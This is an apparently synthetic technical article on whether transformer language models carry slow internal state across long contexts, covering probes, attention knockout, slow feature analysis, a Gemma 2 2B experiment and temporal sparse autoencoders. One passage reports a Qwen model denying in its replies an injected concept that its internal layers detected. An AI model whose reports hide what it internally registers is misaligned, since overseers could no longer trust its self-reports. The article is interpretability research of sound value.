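# Do language models carry slowly varying internal state about their situation across a context?

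## What carrying a state could mean in a transformer

In a long conversation, much of the information a large language model needs to predict the next words changes slowly or not at all, such as who the user is, which task is under way, which character the model is playing, and whether the exchange is a test. The model might keep an assessment such as "this user works in medicine" active in its internals throughout, store it in one place and retrieve it when needed, or infer it again from the earlier text each time. The difference matters to anyone who wants to read a model's assessments from its internals or change them.

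For example, a user mentions near the start of a conversation that she is a nurse, then asks about her rota, a broken dishwasher and a birthday cake. About two thousand words later, she asks for the maximum dose of a painkiller, and the model answers in the terms it would use for a professional. Some part of the computation linked that answer to the earlier mention of her job, and the rival accounts differ over where the information about her job was held during the unrelated questions in between.

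### Tokens, layers and attention

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a position in the sequence. The context is all the text the model has before it when it produces the next token. At each position the model computes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. It starts out encoding little more than the identity of the token. A stack of layers, often several dozen, then reads from it and adds to it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the work of layer $\ell$ at position $i$ as

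$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $m$ comes from a small feed-forward network that works on that position alone, and $a$ comes from attention. The numbers inside the model at any point are its activations.

Information moves between positions only through attention. Each position computes a query, which is compared with the key of every earlier position. Where the two match well, attention adds the earlier position's value to the later position's residual stream. A mask prevents any position from reading later ones, so the vectors at a word such as "nurse" don't change when the user writes more. To avoid recomputing them, the software stores old keys and values in the key-value cache and reads them for each new token.

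A recurrent neural network, the older design for sequences, has a single state vector of fixed size and computes each new state from the last one and the new input, $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$. Anything the network retains about the nurse has to be in that vector at every step, because nothing else is carried forward. A transformer instead adds new vectors with each token and keeps the earlier ones available. *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (2026) adds a recurrent state to a pretrained transformer. That state takes the same amount of memory regardless of the number of previous exchanges, while an ordinary transformer's cache grows with every token.

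The cache holds no information that the residual stream lacks, because keys and values are fixed projections of the residual vectors and can be recomputed from them. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) discarded and recomputed the keys and values in six models of up to 4 billion parameters, and the models produced exactly the same tokens as before. A search through the residual stream at all positions therefore covers everything in the cache.

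A given model's residual vectors depend only on the text, so running it twice on the same transcript produces the same activations, apart from rounding differences. "State" here can therefore only mean something the model has computed from the text so far.

Edited caches are an exception, because software for AI agents sometimes deletes old text but keeps the cache for what came after it. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts* that the model computed those remaining entries while the deleted text was visible. In *MEMENTO* (2026), models write short summaries of their own reasoning, and the software then hides the reasoning. When the researchers kept the words of the summaries but recomputed their cached entries without the hidden blocks, performance fell by 15 points, so the vectors at a word can evidently hold much more information than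 the word itself.

### Reading and changing activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes the activations at a position and predicts some property, such as whether the user works in medicine. A researcher trains it on conversations where the answer is known. The trained weights define a direction in activation space, and an activation's projection onto that direction is used to measure how strongly the property is present. High accuracy shows that a linear readout can recover the information, but not that the model uses it. A probe that is too capable may also learn to do the task by itself, a problem that Wu, Morris and Levine took care to rule out in their experiments for *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024).

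Steering tests whether the model uses a direction in its activations. The researcher adds the direction, removes it or limits it, and observes how the output changes. Patching is a similar method that copies activations from a run on one text into a run on another. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers don't have to choose a property in advance, but they then have to work out what each feature represents.

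Geva and colleagues' method, attention knockout, blocks attention between two positions by setting the attention score to minus infinity, which makes the weight zero. They tried it on GPT-2 and GPT-J, two early models, with prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". Blocking attention from the last position to the subject's name across a band of middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%.

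### Three hypotheses

In the first account of the nurse case, continuous presence, the model represents her profession at nearly every position, including those about cake. In the second, retrieval on demand, the model infers her profession early, stores it at a few positions, and retrieves it when the dosage question arrives. In the third, recomputation, the model stores no conclusion. When the question arrives, it attends to the original clues and infers her profession from them again. The three accounts make different predictions.

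| Hypothesis | A probe at every position | Blocking attention from the question and answer to earlier text | Editing the activations at one earlier position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous presence | Detects the profession nearly everywhere | Has little effect unless the block covers most of the conversation | Has little effect, because the neighbouring positions still hold the value |
| Retrieval on demand | Detects it at the storing positions and again at the question, with a gap between | Removes the effect if the block covers the storing positions | Changes the answer at a storing position and does nothing elsewhere |
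| Recomputation | Detects no conclusion until the question arrives | Removes the effect if the block covers the original clues | Changes the answer only if the edit alters the clues |

We learn little from editing the position where the model is about to answer, because on every account the user's profession must be represented there by then. Retrieval is also hard to distinguish from recomputation if the user writes "I'm a nurse", because the clue is nearly the same as the conclusion. They are easier to distinguish if she says only that she has just finished a night shift spent hanging drips, because the model then has to infer her profession.

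A value can't be passed from each token to the next indefinitely, because a position can read from earlier positions only what they computed in lower layers. Each pass uses up a layer, so in a model with 80 layers the chain would end after about 80 tokens. The profession could still be continuously present if each position read it directly from an earlier one, at any distance, and wrote it into its own residual stream. Models can do something like this on request. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. The researchers used the Jacobian lens, a method that lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the top entry across a range of layers was "orange".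 Across many such trials without the instruction, the target concept almost never appeared. The experiment shows that a model can hold a concept while processing unrelated text, but it is weak evidence that models do so without being told to.

*Random Attention* (2026) compares ways of discarding cache entries during long chains of reasoning. Keeping only the most recent entries, and so none of the prompt, brought scores as low as 0.09. Discarding reasoning entries at random did little harm as long as the prompt stayed. This suggests that the recent positions did not hold everything the task required. But reasoning problems depend on exact details, and a coarse fact such as a profession could still be present at every position.

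Retrieval on demand has the most detailed mechanism. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked what one character believes a container holds. The model tags characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance. It stores one copy of a tag beside the drink, as an address, and another at the end of the question, as a pointer. Attention then matches the two copies and retrieves the drink.

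The evidence for the pointer comes from copying activations between two stories, one whose answer was coffee and one whose answer was tea. Copying the activation at the final colon from the tea story into the coffee story, at layers 34 to 52, made the model answer "beer", the other drink in the coffee story. Neither run would have given that answer by itself. The copy transferred a pointer to "the first drink mentioned", which the model then followed in the coffee story. Past layer 56, the same operation transferred the word "tea" itself, in all 80 cases. These stories are only a few sentences long and state their facts outright, so they are weaker evidence that a model could retrieve a judgement about a user from 2,000 tokens earlier in the same way.

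A model may store a conclusion away from the words that led to it. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, changed single fields in a prompt and found, across four model families, that the field's own key and value drove under 1% of the resulting decision. The model had already written the conclusion onto later tokens during its first pass through the prompt. Similarly, the nurse's profession might be stored at the end of her sentence or message. If so, a researcher who blocked only the word "nurse" would wrongly conclude that the model had stored nothing. These traces seem to be local. Yu and colleagues deleted one of two matching facts from a long text, then recomputed 2% of what followed, choosing the regions most relevant to the next question. Five models then answered correctly in 89.6 to 100% of cases.

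A model often has several routes to the same fact, so experiments that block attention are easy to misread. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studies a model that takes images as well as text. The prompt names a shape and ends in a colon, and the model must then give a letter that it reads from the image. Blocking the colon from attending to the shape token left the answer intact in 99.7% of cases. Blocking the tokens in between from attending to it left the answer intact in 90.6%. The figure fell to 25.3% when no later token could attend to the shape. Either of the first two experiments alone would suggest that the shape token hardly matters.

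Training gives a model a reason to compute information it may never need, rather than wait and work it out when needed, because the error at a later token also adjusts what the model computes at earlier ones. Wu and colleagues tested this with a task whose input is a list of random numbers. At some positions the target is the current number, and at others it is a sum of sines of the ten numbers before it. A model can compute each sine as the number arrives and store it, or compute all ten when the sum is needed. Small transformers with ordinary training stored them. In the version where one position in ten required the sum, the loss rose from 0.016 to 0.97 when the researchers stopped later errors from influencing earlier computation, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero.

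On ordinary language, by contrast, GPT-2 lost little under the same restriction, which suggests that the information it makes available to later tokens is mostly what it needed for the current one. Wu and colleagues call this information breadcrumbs, as opposed to pre-caching, in which a model computes information specifically for later tokens. They found that pre-caching was no longer negligible in Pythia 2.8B, a larger model. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also favored the breadcrumbs explanation, for Google's Gemma 2. If that explanation holds for today's much larger models, they would probably carry information steadily mainly when it helps predict almost every word, as the language of the conversation does. They would be less likely to keep representing a user's job as a nurse while writing a cake recipe, because it does little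 to help predict the recipe's words.

### Holding a value and updating one

Her profession is a held value, which stays the same once set. Suppose she also reports a patient's doses message by message: 500 mg at eight, another 500 mg at noon, then that the patient vomited up the noon dose. The amount still in the patient is an updated variable, which changes with these reports and is much harder for a transformer to track.

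Recurrent networks in the 1990s commonly struggled to keep one early item across a long gap, which was known as the latch problem. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, call this "entirely trivial" for a transformer, which can look the item up. A correct answer to the nurse at token 2,000 is therefore no evidence that the model carried anything in between.

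The number of layers limits how many times a transformer can update a state in sequence, because each new state that depends on the last one has to sit in a higher layer. But some chains of updates collapse into one step. For example, a total of doses is a sum over all the messages that mention one. The model can do others in a tree. To tell whether a string of $n$ ones and zeros has an odd number of ones, it can combine neighbours in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and finish in about $\log_2 n$ layers. It can also write an intermediate result from a high layer into its visible reasoning, then read it back in at the bottom layer as ordinary text.

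When none of this happens, the model loses track. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Fast to think of a number for the user to guess. It replied "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70, which no number can satisfy. An updated variable's old values also remain at earlier positions. If the nurse later explains that she is still a student, those positions still represent a qualified nurse, and attention has to favour the newer entry. The broadest updated variable would be a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden causes of the text given everything read so far.

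### Four tests

A claim that a model carries slow internal state needs evidence that the signal changes slowly, that a probe can decode it, that it affects behaviour, and that it doesn't merely reflect steady wording in the context.

A slow signal has a long timescale, meaning that it stays correlated with its earlier values over many tokens. A probe's reading of the nurse's profession, for example, should hold steady over hundreds of tokens rather than change at each comma. Researchers can also search for slow directions without specifying beforehand what they should represent. To pass the decoding test, a probe must be accurate on conversations outside its training set and at positions throughout the context. If it works only at the end of the user's message, the model may have stored just a single copy of the information there.

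To test whether a signal affects behaviour, a researcher changes the signal and checks whether the answer changes, but the result can depend on when the researcher checks. In the *Global Workspace* experiments, researchers injected the concept "lightning" into the activations over a user's message, and the model reported lightning only when the conversation reached the question of what it had detected. Editing the signal for the nurse's profession might likewise change the dosage but not the cake recipe. A model's replies can also fail to reveal an effect. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model denied in its replies that anything had happened, while its middle layers showed clear signs of detection.

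The most common mistake is to take steady wording for a carried state. A nurse's conversation tends to stay full of clinical vocabulary, so a probe at token 1,500 may be picking up the last few sentences. One check is a surface-text baseline, which is the accuracy a classifier reaches from the words alone. A stricter check uses two transcripts that differ only in the early sentence, which has "nurse" in one and "florist" in the other. Even the model's replies are identical. Any difference in the activations during the cake passage must then have come from that sentence through attention.

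The *Global Workspace* experiments contain a version of this design. The model read the same passage after being asked either what the next word would be or what part of speech it would be. When asked for the part of speech, the model correctly answered "adjective", and that label appeared in the lens at three positions of the passage. The label appeared at none when the model was asked for the next word, although the word it predicted, "unacceptable", is an adjective. The passage was the same and the model used the property in both cases, so whether the label appeared depended on what the model had to do with the property.

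## Finding slow directions in activations

Slow feature analysis is one way to search for slow directions without choosing a property in advance. It takes a signal with many components, such as the residual stream read token by token, and finds the combinations of components that change least from step to step. Wiskott and Sejnowski developed the method in *Slow feature analysis* (2002) to extract features that stay the same while the raw signal changes. In a video, for example, every pixel may change between frames while the object in view stays the same.

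The reading at each token depends only on the activations at that token. Averaging over the last hundred tokens would make almost any signal look slow, but the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *Slow Feature Analysis (SFA)* calls such filtering "cheap but useless". Without averaging, a slow reading means that the information is available at nearly every position, as continuous presence predicts. How it got there remains unclear, since the model may have copied it from an earlier position or worked it out again from the nearby words.

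### Minimising change

Let $x_t$ be the vector of activations at token $t$, with the average activation already subtracted. A direction $w$ turns it into a single reading, $y_t = w^\top x_t$. The linear form of the method looks for the direction with the smallest mean squared step,

$$\Delta(y) = \langle (y_{t+1} - y_t)^2 \rangle$$

where the angle brackets stand for an average over tokens. Without further conditions the answer would be useless, since a reading of zero everywhere never changes. The method therefore imposes three constraints:

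$$\langle y_i \rangle = 0, \qquad \langle y_i^2 \rangle = 1, \qquad \langle y_i y_j \rangle = 0 \ \text{ for } j < i$$

The readings must have zero mean and unit variance, and each new one must be uncorrelated with those already found. The variance constraint excludes constant features, and the decorrelation constraint excludes redundant ones (Schüler and Wiskott, 2025, *Slow Feature Analysis as Variational Inference Objective*). Without the zero-mean constraint, a constant signal comes out first whenever the method can produce one, because nothing is slower than a constant (Seabrook and Wiskott, 2024, *What is the relation between Slow Feature Analysis and the Successor Representation?*).

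Expanding the square gives a more familiar quantity. The two squared terms each average to 1, which leaves

$$\Delta(y) = 2 - 2\langle y_t\, y_{t+1} \rangle = 2(1 - C_1)$$

where $C_1$ is the correlation between the reading at one token and the reading at the next. Minimising the step is the same as maximising this lag-one correlation.

To find the best direction, write $C(0)$ for the covariance matrix of the activations and $C(1)$ for the covariance between activations one token apart, averaged with its own transpose to make it symmetric. The reading then has variance $w^\top C(0)\, w$ and lag-one covariance $w^\top C(1)\, w$. Maximising the second while holding the first at 1 leads to a generalised eigenvalue problem:

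$$C(1)\, w = \lambda\, C(0)\, w$$

Each solution $w$ is a direction, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the lag-one correlation of its reading. Sorting by $\lambda$ from largest to smallest puts the slowest direction first. The readings of different directions are uncorrelated, so one calculation satisfies all the constraints.

Time-lagged independent component analysis, or TICA, solves the same equation with a lag of any length $\tau$ in place of one. At lag one it finds the same directions as linear slow feature analysis. Perez-Hernandez, Paul and colleagues (2013), in *Identification of slow molecular order parameters for Markov model construction*, used it to find the slow changes of shape in simulated protein fragments. They convert each eigenvalue into a time constant,

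$$t = -\frac{\tau}{\ln |\lambda|}$$

which is the time a correlation takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value if it fades exponentially.

### Two signals

A signal with unit variance and a lag-one correlation of 0.99 has a mean squared step of $2(1 - 0.99) = 0.02$, so its typical step is about 0.14 standard deviations. If the lag-one correlation is 0.5 instead, the mean squared step is $2(1 - 0.5) = 1.0$ and the typical step is a whole standard deviation. The time constants of the two signals are about 99.5 tokens and 1.4 tokens. If their correlations decay exponentially, the first signal still has a correlation of 0.90 after ten tokens and the second has practically none.

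A model is unlikely to keep slow and fast signals on separate coordinates. Suppose one coordinate holds the slow signal plus three times the fast one, and another holds only three times the fast one. Their lag-one correlations are 0.55 and 0.50, so neither looks slow. Solving the eigenvalue problem shows that subtracting the second coordinate from the first recovers the slow signal exactly, with $\lambda = 0.99$. Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks directions by variance, so its first direction would have a lag-one correlation of 0.51. Its last direction would be close to the slow one, with under 3% of the variance. Perez-Hernandez and colleagues preferred TICA for the same reason, since the largest motions of a molecule need not be the slowest.

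A time constant calculated from a single lag can mislead when the correlation doesn't fade exponentially. For example, if a steady state accounts for 30% of a reading's variance and independent noise at each token accounts for the rest, the correlation is about 0.3 at lag one and still about 0.3 hundreds of tokens later. Yet the time constant calculated from lag one is only 0.8 tokens. Language has structure at many scales, from phrases to chapters, so we should expect correlation curves with long tails. It is safer to search at several lags and look at the whole curve.

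### Slow directions in Gemma 2 2B

In a preliminary experiment in 2026, a researcher applied a multi-lag version of TICA to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The activations came from the model's 2,304-dimensional residual stream at layer 12, near the middle of the model. The texts were 5,000 documents of 1,024 tokens each from C4, a public collection of web pages. The researcher fitted directions on 4,000 of them and kept 500 for validation and 500 for a final test.

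The experiment compared 256 time-lagged directions with 512 random directions and the top 256 PCA directions. To measure a direction's timescale, the researcher projected every activation onto it and subtracted each document's mean projection. The researcher then correlated the resulting values $k$ tokens apart within each document, for every lag $k$, and averaged the correlation curves over documents. The timescale is the first lag at which the average curve falls below a fixed threshold.

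The 90th-percentile timescale was 1 token for both the random directions and the PCA directions, even though the PCA directions carry the most variance. It was 17 tokens for the time-lagged directions. To find how many directions account for the slowness, the researcher added up the amount by which each direction's timescale exceeded that of the median random direction. About 31 directions accounted for 80% of the total excess.

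These 31 directions are nearly orthogonal, so they aren't copies of a few. But the optimiser might still have found isolated slow directions in a space where most others change quickly. To check, the researcher measured how quickly random mixtures of the 31 change, then repeated the test using only the slowest few.

| Random mixtures of | Median timescale (tokens) |
|---|---|
| The slowest direction alone | 492 |
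| The slowest 2 | 298 |
| The slowest 5 | 116 |
| The slowest 13 | 30 |
| All 31 | 25 |
| Only those ranked 17 to 31 | 14 |
| The 31 largest PCA directions | 1.5 |
| All 2,304 dimensions | 1 |

Generic mixtures of the 31 directions are slow too, so the directions span a slow subspace, but some are much slower than others. The participation ratio, $(\sum_i e_i)^2 / \sum_i e_i^2$, where $e_i$ is the excess timescale of direction $i$, is a standard estimate of how many directions contribute substantially. It would be 31 if all contributed equally and 1 if one direction accounted for all the excess, and it was about five. A typical time-lagged direction holds its value for a sentence or so, and only a handful last for a hundred tokens or more. In the conversation with the nurse, a direction representing her job would have to hold its value for 2,000 tokens, which is longer than any document in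 the experiment.

As a control, the researcher shuffled the tokens within each document, which keeps the same words but destroys their order. The 90th-percentile timescale fell from 17 tokens to 1, so the slow readings don't come merely from which words a document contains. They could still come from the way words cluster. A paragraph about tax repeats "tax" and "income", and shuffling scatters those repetitions. The researcher proposes shuffling whole sentences and paraphrasing the text as stricter controls.

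The researcher also tested whether any slowness exists outside the directions found. He or she fitted a new set of 128 time-lagged directions on separate documents, removed the original slow directions from the activations, and measured the new set again. The new set's long timescales almost entirely disappeared. Removing 256 random directions instead barely changed them, but removing the largest PCA directions eliminated them just as thoroughly, even though each of those directions is fast by itself.

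This is possible because two components can be uncorrelated at the same token and still predict each other across tokens. Suppose two PCA components, scaled to unit variance, each have a correlation of 0.5 with their own next value and 0.45 with the other's next value. Their sum, rescaled to unit variance, has a lag-one correlation of 0.95. The slow directions in Gemma are combinations of this kind, and it takes 246 PCA components to capture half of the slow subspace. The removal test therefore shows that slowness occupies few dimensions, but it doesn't show that the model keeps slow information separate from its other work.

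### What the slow directions encode

Almost any direction can be given a plausible label from the tokens where its reading is highest. The researcher therefore counted how many of the 500 validation documents contained a run of at least eight tokens with readings in the top 5%. The median was 126 documents for random mixtures of the slow directions and 18 for mixtures of the 31 largest PCA directions.

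The passages with the highest and lowest readings differed mainly in register, subject area, formatting and source. Some directions picked out legal and privacy boilerplate, and others picked out page templates or artifacts left by the software that collected the pages. These labels are coarse and come from a small sample, and the researcher treats them as exploratory. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which uses an SAE method with a timescale for each feature, similarly reports that its slow features appear to capture broad topics.

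Register fits the breadcrumbs explanation, because knowing that a page is a privacy policy helps the model predict nearly every word. But almost any twenty words of a privacy policy reveal its register, so a reading that stays high throughout could mean either that the model identified the genre in the first line and kept that information, or that it recognised legal prose anew in each clause. The experiment had no surface-text baseline to distinguish the two.

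The corpus, C4, also contained little of what would make up a model's situation. A web page generally has no user whose background the model could infer, no assigned task, and no exchange that might be a test. The method can find only what varies in the texts it is given, so failing to find directions for these features in C4 is not evidence that models lack them. A search through long conversations might find quite different directions.

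Slow directions found on web pages also don't show whether a model can update a value along a fixed direction. Legal register, for example, is a value the model holds rather than updates. The researcher proposes looking for updated variables in multi-step proofs or long programs with a labelled running quantity, such as a count. A slow direction carries an updated variable if its reading follows the count as it changes, and a held one if its reading follows only the kind of document.

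### What subtracting the mean removes

The timescale measure can miss state that stays constant throughout a conversation, which is a serious limitation here. Suppose the model represents the nurse's profession at exactly the same strength at every position in her conversation. Subtracting the conversation's mean makes this reading zero throughout. The estimator also leaves out documents in which a reading hardly varies, so the steadiest possible state would drop out of the calculation. If the strength varies slightly, the estimator measures the timescale of that variation. The search for directions used an average over the training tokens, so it could have found such a direction, but the measurement would then have scored it as fast.

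We know that the discarded part has content. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split the activation at position $t$ of text $c$ into four parts:

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average effect of a position, $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average effect of a text, and the last term is the remainder. Subtracting a document's mean removes $\mathrm{ctx}_c$. Song and Zhong found that the $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ vectors cluster by document and topic. In GPT-2 on web text, vectors from the same cluster had an average cosine similarity of 0.44, compared with 0.10 for vectors from different clusters.

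Seabrook and Wiskott give half a cosine wave as the slowest possible signal of finite length once constants are excluded. This wave moves steadily from one extreme to the other, so a state that drifts in one direction through a document counts as slower than one that holds steady with small fluctuations. A model's representation of its position in the text could produce such a drift. Song and Zhong found that the positional part of the activations is smooth and dominated by low frequencies. Its size relative to the centred activations as a whole was 0.76 to 0.84 in GPT-2 but only 0.07 to 0.21 in Llama 2, so position is probably a smaller problem in newer models.

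There is still good reason to subtract each sequence's mean, because no analysis of timescales can show whether it reflects a state the model carries from token to token or just a document that contains more of certain words. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured how strongly whole activation vectors in Gemma 2 9B resemble those at earlier positions. The resemblance falls with distance and then levels off at a plateau, which is higher in deeper layers. The plateau comes from the sequence mean, and it was all that remained when they shuffled the positions.

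Researchers can avoid this problem with the paired nurse and florist transcripts by subtracting one transcript's activations from the other's at each position after the sentence that differs. This cancels the effects of position and shared wording, so a profession that the model carries forward would appear as a constant difference. Slow feature analysis could be run on these differences without subtracting their mean, although nobody appears to have done this in the work described here.

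### Other models and the missing causal test

An experiment on one layer of one small model, with one kind of text, can't establish a general rule, but Cagnetta and Acevedo found partial support for one. They studied five models of up to 9 billion parameters, including Gemma 2 2B, on two other collections of text. In all five, activations at different positions were more correlated in deeper layers. A typical SAE feature also stayed active for more consecutive tokens in deeper layers, though this number levelled off or dipped in the last quarter of the layers. After they subtracted each sequence's mean, the correlations rose only until about the middle of the network. They didn't look for a small slow subspace, so the figures of 31 directions and five modes still come only from that first experiment.

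Cagnetta and Acevedo also tested their measure on data whose structure they knew. They trained a small transformer on artificial 32-token sentences in which a hierarchy of hidden variables governs blocks of 2, 4, 8 or more tokens. In the deeper layers, the correlation curve dropped in steps at the distances where these blocks ended. Each step appeared during training just as the model learned the corresponding level of the hierarchy. At least in this setting, long correlations came from hidden variables that the model kept encoding for as long as they applied.

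Like slow feature analysis, their method assumes that a state lies along the same direction wherever it appears. If a model represented the nurse's profession along one direction in her first message and along another a thousand tokens later, both methods would miss it.

We don't yet know whether the model uses its slow directions. In Gemma, they overlap with the outputs of attention more than random directions do, even after a correction for the variance that all these subspaces share. This is consistent with attention maintaining them, but doesn't prove it. The removal test can't show whether the model uses them either, because the researcher removed directions from activations that the model had already computed, which couldn't affect its output. Cagnetta and Acevedo used the same kind of removal. Deleting one persistent SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B lowered the correlations within its active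 stretch by 3 to 4%, while deleting an active but short-lived feature had no measurable effect. A causal test would remove or steer a slow direction while the model is running, then check whether the model's behaviour changes hundreds of tokens later or only in the next few words.

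## Sparse autoencoders that separate slow from fast features

The slow directions in Gemma each mixed many coordinates, and the researcher could give them only coarse labels. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) divide the same activations into thousands of features that people can inspect one at a time. But an ordinary SAE tends to learn features for words and phrases, such as "The" at the start of a sentence, and few that would stay active when a conversation changes topic. Five methods change the training to bring out slower features. Most average over tokens or use earlier ones, so they could produce a slow feature even if the model itself carried no lasting state.

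### Why ordinary SAEs favour words

An ordinary SAE encodes the activation vector $x_t$ at each token as a list of feature strengths $f_t$ and rebuilds the vector from them:

$$f_t = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, x_t + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x}_t = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, f_t + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets all but the strongest features to zero. In most of the experiments below on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M, it keeps about 20 of 16,384 features. Training minimises the squared error $\|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2$, summed over tokens. Each token contributes to this sum separately, so their order doesn't matter, and researchers usually shuffle them. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) show that this objective amounts to assuming that the features at one token are independent of those at every other. In real activations, however, they found that the preceding 500 tokens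 accounted for up to 80% of the variance of the next activation.

The limit on active features adds to the problem. If 20 features can be active at each token, a 100-token passage has 2,000 slots. A feature for "this user works in medicine" that stayed active throughout would take up 100 of them, and at each token it would have to reduce the reconstruction error more than the word-level feature it displaced. This is hard because much of a token's representation has to encode the token's place in the context and what comes next, as Der, Kamath and Thompson explain in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026).

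An SAE can also make a steady signal flicker. Suppose the model represents the nurse's profession at nearly the same strength at every token, and that strength is close to the minimum needed to rank among the 20 strongest features. The feature will then switch on and off as other features get stronger or weaker. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar effect in video. The correlation between consecutive frames was 0.435 in a vision model's raw activations and 0.277 after an ordinary SAE had encoded them.

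### Comparing neighbouring tokens

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, set aside 20% of the features for high-level content before training starts. These features have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves, and the other 80% supply what is missing. A further loss makes the high-level features at one token, $z_t$, resemble those at the token before. For a batch of $N$ pairs of adjacent tokens, with $s$ as cosine similarity, it is

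$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{contr}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)})}{\sum_{j} \exp s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)})}$$

plus a mirror-image term that swaps the two tokens' roles. The loss falls when a token's high-level features match those of its own predecessor better than those of the other pairs in the batch. This comparison does the job of the unit-variance constraint in slow feature analysis, since features that never changed would match every text equally well. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced it with a plain penalty on the difference between neighbours, probe scores fell by 0.07 for the subject of a text and by 0.10 for which exam question a token came from.

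In Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, small sets of features from SAEs trained with the contrastive loss identified both properties better than small sets from ordinary SAEs, and reconstruction was almost as good. This loss compares each token only with the one before it. In a variant for Pythia, Bhalla and colleagues instead compared each token with a randomly chosen one fewer than 25 places back. The score for identifying the question rose by 0.11, while the score for part of speech fell by 0.10.

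### Predicting from context

Lubana and colleagues don't reserve any features. Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part that the context predicts and a part that is new:

$$x_t \approx D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t}$$

Both parts use the same dictionary of directions, $D$. An attention layer computes the predictable code $z_{p,t}$ as a weighted average over earlier tokens, and an ordinary sparse encoder computes the novel code $z_{n,t}$ from the remainder. Training minimises the squared error of the sum but limits only the number of active novel features. The predictable code can therefore represent a topic that runs through a whole passage without using up the limited number of features available for individual words.

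To check that this method separates slow from fast features, Lubana and colleagues split Gemma's activations by frequency into a slow half and a fast half with equal energy. They compared each code with each half, on a scale where 1 means identical structure. The predictable code scored 0.75 with the slow half and 0.18 with the fast half, while the novel code scored 0.19 and 0.75. Ordinary SAEs scored about 0.36 and 0.54, so they resemble the fast half more. In chat transcripts, only the predictable code cleanly separated the user's tokens from the assistant's, though a reader could usually tell from the text who was speaking.

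They also ran one causal test. The model read a long random walk over a small graph whose nodes were everyday words, so it could learn which words were neighbours only from the context. For four of the nine nodes, editing the last token's activation with the predictable code shifted the model's next word to the chosen node's neighbours. None of the other codes produced this shift. The model must therefore use some of the information the predictable code captures, at least when it is about to answer.

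The method works best near the middle of a model. The novel part dominated at about 81% of the depth of a Llama model. This fits Cagnetta and Acevedo's finding that the persistence of SAE features levels off or dips in the last quarter of the layers.

### A decay rate for each feature

A Persistent SAE lets training choose how long each feature lasts. The encoder still computes a new activation $a_t$ from the current token alone, but each feature also keeps a running state:

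$$h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\, a_t$$

The decoder rebuilds the model's activation from $h_t$. Each feature has its own $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.999, and training raises $\lambda$ for features where carrying the old value forward reduces the error.

Suppose a feature activates only at the word "nurse", with strength 1. After $k$ more tokens its state is $(1-\lambda)\lambda^k$. If it instead activates with strength 1 at every token from "nurse" onwards, its state at that point is $1-\lambda^{k+1}$.

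| Tokens after "nurse" | Activates once, λ = 0.5 | Activates once, λ = 0.99 | Activates every time, λ = 0.5 | Activates every time, λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.0099 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.0090 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.0037 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

The state with $\lambda = 0.5$ halves at each token, and the state with $\lambda = 0.99$ takes 69 tokens to halve. But a single mention barely raises the slower state, which becomes strong only if something keeps activating the feature. Even at the maximum $\lambda$ of 0.999, a single mention would leave a state of 0.001, and about 14% of that would remain when the nurse asks about the painkiller 2,000 tokens later. The running state therefore suits a topic the text keeps returning to. It could track a profession mentioned once only if the model's own activations kept representing the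 profession.

Before training any of these, the researchers behind *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* tested whether features of ordinary SAEs persist. They took the tokens where a feature was active and projected the model's activations $\tau$ tokens later onto the feature's direction. They then calculated how much of the initial rise was left:

$$R(\tau) = \frac{\text{mean projection } \tau \text{ tokens after activation} - \text{overall mean}}{\text{mean projection at activation} - \text{overall mean}}$$

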